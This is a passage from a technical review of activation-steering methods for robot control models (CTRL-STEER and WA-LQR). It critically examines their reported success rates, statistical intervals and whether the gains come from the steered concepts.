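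They trained a separate controller for each task, starting from the PID controller's behaviour, and compared it with unsteered OpenVLA and with constant clamping at 5, 10 and 20. Each of LIBERO's 40 tasks had 20 seeded runs. The table averages the published results over the four suites.

| Method | Height steering: mean height | Success | Speed steering: mean speed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
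| Unsteered | 0.792 m | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s | 71.4% |
| Constant, 5 | 0.791 m | 70.8% | 14.4 cm/s | 71.6% |
| Constant, 20 | 0.756 m | 27.4% | 12.3 cm/s | under 2% |
| PID | 0.791 m | 71.0% | 14.3 cm/s | 72.5% |
| Learned controller | 0.787 m | 73.9% | 14.2 cm/s | 76.1% |

The learned controller had the highest success rates, but on average it did not raise the arm or speed it up. A measure that counts only speeds above 20 cm a second also barely changed (3.0 before and 2.9 after). Babu and colleagues explain that the controller weakens the intervention when height or speed would endanger the task, which fits their example of a mug entering a microwave. But across all of LIBERO, it's hard to call the result steering.

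The gain in success is modest too. With 800 runs per method, success improves by 4.8 percentage points under speed steering, with an interval of roughly 0.4 to 9 if we treat the runs as independent. Under height steering, the interval includes zero. Because the runs used fixed seeds, counting those that changed from failure to success and from success to failure would give a more precise estimate, but the tables give only totals.

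Results were better on simulated pick-and-place tasks from BridgeData V2, a collection of robot demonstrations. The learned controller raised average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm a second and success from 40% to 48.9%. A constant clamp of 20 reached 25.2 cm a second but succeeded in only 14.9% of runs.

The paper's "area above threshold" can mislead as a measure of height because it adds up the height above a fixed level over the whole run, so a robot that fails and hovers until the time limit scores well. On X-VLA, constant clamping raised this area from 162 to 627, while the hand's average height fell from 1.041 to 1.020 metres.

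Starting training from the PID controller also seems to improve success. In the text, training without it cut success from 75% to 65%, but in the detailed results for speed steering, success averages 76.1% with it and 71.0% without it. Either way, the controller trained from scratch did no better than the unsteered model. The finished controller adds about 12% to the time per step.

### Steering a model that predicts video

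A world action model predicts both how the scene will change and what the robot should do, and is usually adapted from a video generator. Cosmos-Policy generates future images and actions together. Other models predict future frames and derive actions from them. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026) introduces LingBot-VA, which learns to predict frames and actions at the same time but has a separate module for each.

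Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, asked whether steering could protect world action models from a shifted camera, an unusual gripper starting position, or random image noise. They first checked whether a simple boundary separates activations from good and bad cases. Because some boundary can always separate a few examples with thousands of activations each, they reduced the activations to three dimensions with PCA before fitting one. The groups separated well in Cosmos-Policy and in DiT4DiT, another world action model, but poorly in LingBot-VA, so the researchers predicted that steering would work in the first two.

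Their controller, WA-LQR, adapts a method that Hong, Chan and colleagues (2026) developed for text-to-video generators in *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control*. LQR stands for linear quadratic regulator, a standard way to balance remaining error against effort. The state $z_l$ is a compressed version of the activations at layer $l$, with 64 numbers, and the control $u_l$ is an addition to that layer's output. Near the usual activations, each layer acts almost linearly:

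$$\delta z_{l+1} \approx A_l\,\delta z_l + B_l\,u_l$$

Let $v_l$ be the direction from perturbed to clean activations, and $\beta_l^*$ the desired strength along it. The controller measures the shortfall $\varepsilon_l = \beta_l^* - v_l \cdot z_l$, sets $\delta z_l = -\varepsilon_l v_l$, and minimises

$$\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\big(\delta z_l^\top Q_l\,\delta z_l + u_l^\top R_l\,u_l\big) + \delta z_L^\top Q_L\,\delta z_L$$

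$Q_l$ penalizes the remaining error and $R_l$ penalizes the size of the push. The best push is $u_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_l\,v_l$, with gains $K_l$ computed in advance. It is proportional to the shortfall, so it is zero when there is no shortfall. In the scalar case, minimizing $q(\varepsilon - u)^2 + ru^2$ gives $u = q\varepsilon/(q + r)$. With $q = 1$, this push corrects 91% of the shortfall when $r = 0.1$ and 10% when $r = 9$.

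WA-LQR's feedback runs from layer to layer within one denoising step of the model, so the effects of an earlier intervention reach it only when they change the model's next input. CTRL-STEER's PID version instead responds to what the robot has just done. Hong and colleagues also raise $R_l$ to make steering fade, but their paper sometimes describes the fading as happening across the actions within a chunk and sometimes across successive chunks.

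The linear approximation was tested by adding random pushes to the activations, scaled to the activations' size, and comparing the predicted response with the real one. The responses agreed closely in direction and size. This is a useful check on the size of the push, although it doesn't show that the steered activations stay within their usual range.

The baselines were the unsteered model, an instruction split into subtasks, and a fixed push along the average difference between clean and perturbed activations. The tests used LIBERO's ten long tasks, usually with 30 runs per task for Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT and 20 for LingBot-VA. The researchers computed the directions on one task and applied them to a group of tasks. These are the average success rates reported by Hong and colleagues:

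| Model and change | Unsteered | Subtask instruction | Fixed push | WA-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy, camera angle | 46.0% | 46.7% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Cosmos-Policy, gripper position | 61.3% | 60.7% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Cosmos-Policy, image noise | 26.7% | 0.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| DiT4DiT, gripper position | 65.7% | – | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| DiT4DiT, image noise | 15.6% | – | 43.3% | 48.9% |
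| LingBot-VA, camera angle | 48.0% | – | 41.0% | 51.0% |
| LingBot-VA, gripper position | 72.0% | – | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| LingBot-VA, image noise | 59.0% | – | 38.0% | 56.0% |

The pattern fits the prediction that steering helps where the groups separate. The paper's headline gain of up to 41% matches the result for the fixed push on Cosmos-Policy with image noise, not WA-LQR. The largest average gain for WA-LQR was about 33 points, on DiT4DiT. On Cosmos-Policy with a shifted camera, WA-LQR beat the unsteered model by 13 points (interval about 2 to 25). It also beat the fixed push by 10 points, but that difference could be chance because its interval runs from −1 to 21. For one task, the paper reports 100.0% ± 0.0% after 30 successes in 30 runs, but the Wilson interval is 89% to 100%.

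The fixed push worked well only within a narrow range of strengths. With image noise, average success on Cosmos-Policy rose from 27% with no push to 67% at a strength of 0.1, then fell to 33% at 0.15 and zero at 0.2. The best strength also differed between tasks. At 0.15, one task still succeeded in 80% of runs, while another had dropped from 77% to 13%. The 67% in the table is the best of eight strengths tested on the same five tasks, which favours the fixed push. Hong and colleagues also searched for WA-LQR's settings but don't report how success varied across them, so we can't tell how much less sensitive it is. They acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will share a direction. They also didn't test random directions, so we don't know how much of the gain depends on the direction chosen.

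### Success by another route

A controller that learns from task success can find any adjustment that helps the robot, whether or not it involves the concept the controller is named after. This seems to have happened in Babu and colleagues' LIBERO experiments, where success rose while height and speed stayed the same. The learned controller may be using the ten neurons as extra inputs for correcting the policy's mistakes. Because it was trained on each task separately and receives the elapsed time, it could also learn which adjustments help at which points in a task.

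One test is to train the same controller on ten randomly chosen neurons. If success rises as much as it did with the named neurons, their names do not explain the gain. A second test ablates part of the trained controller's push instead of part of the hidden state. The experimenter removes the push's component along a direction $d$ that raises the hand, then runs the robot again. If success stays high, the improvement did not come from pushing along $d$, though another direction could still raise the hand.

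WA-LQR isn't trained on task success, but its gripper direction has a similar problem. The researchers obtained it by subtracting failed runs from successful ones, all with a displaced gripper. It could therefore represent any difference between the two groups, such as how close the arm was to the object.

The noise direction's label is better justified, because the direction came from clean and noisy versions of the inputs. A simulator can also render the same scene with and without noise. If steering works by undoing the effect of the noise, it should move the model's command on the noisy image towards its unsteered command on the clean one. This comparison belongs to the first stage, with the scene held still, and would show whether the gain in success comes from the change that the controller was designed to make.
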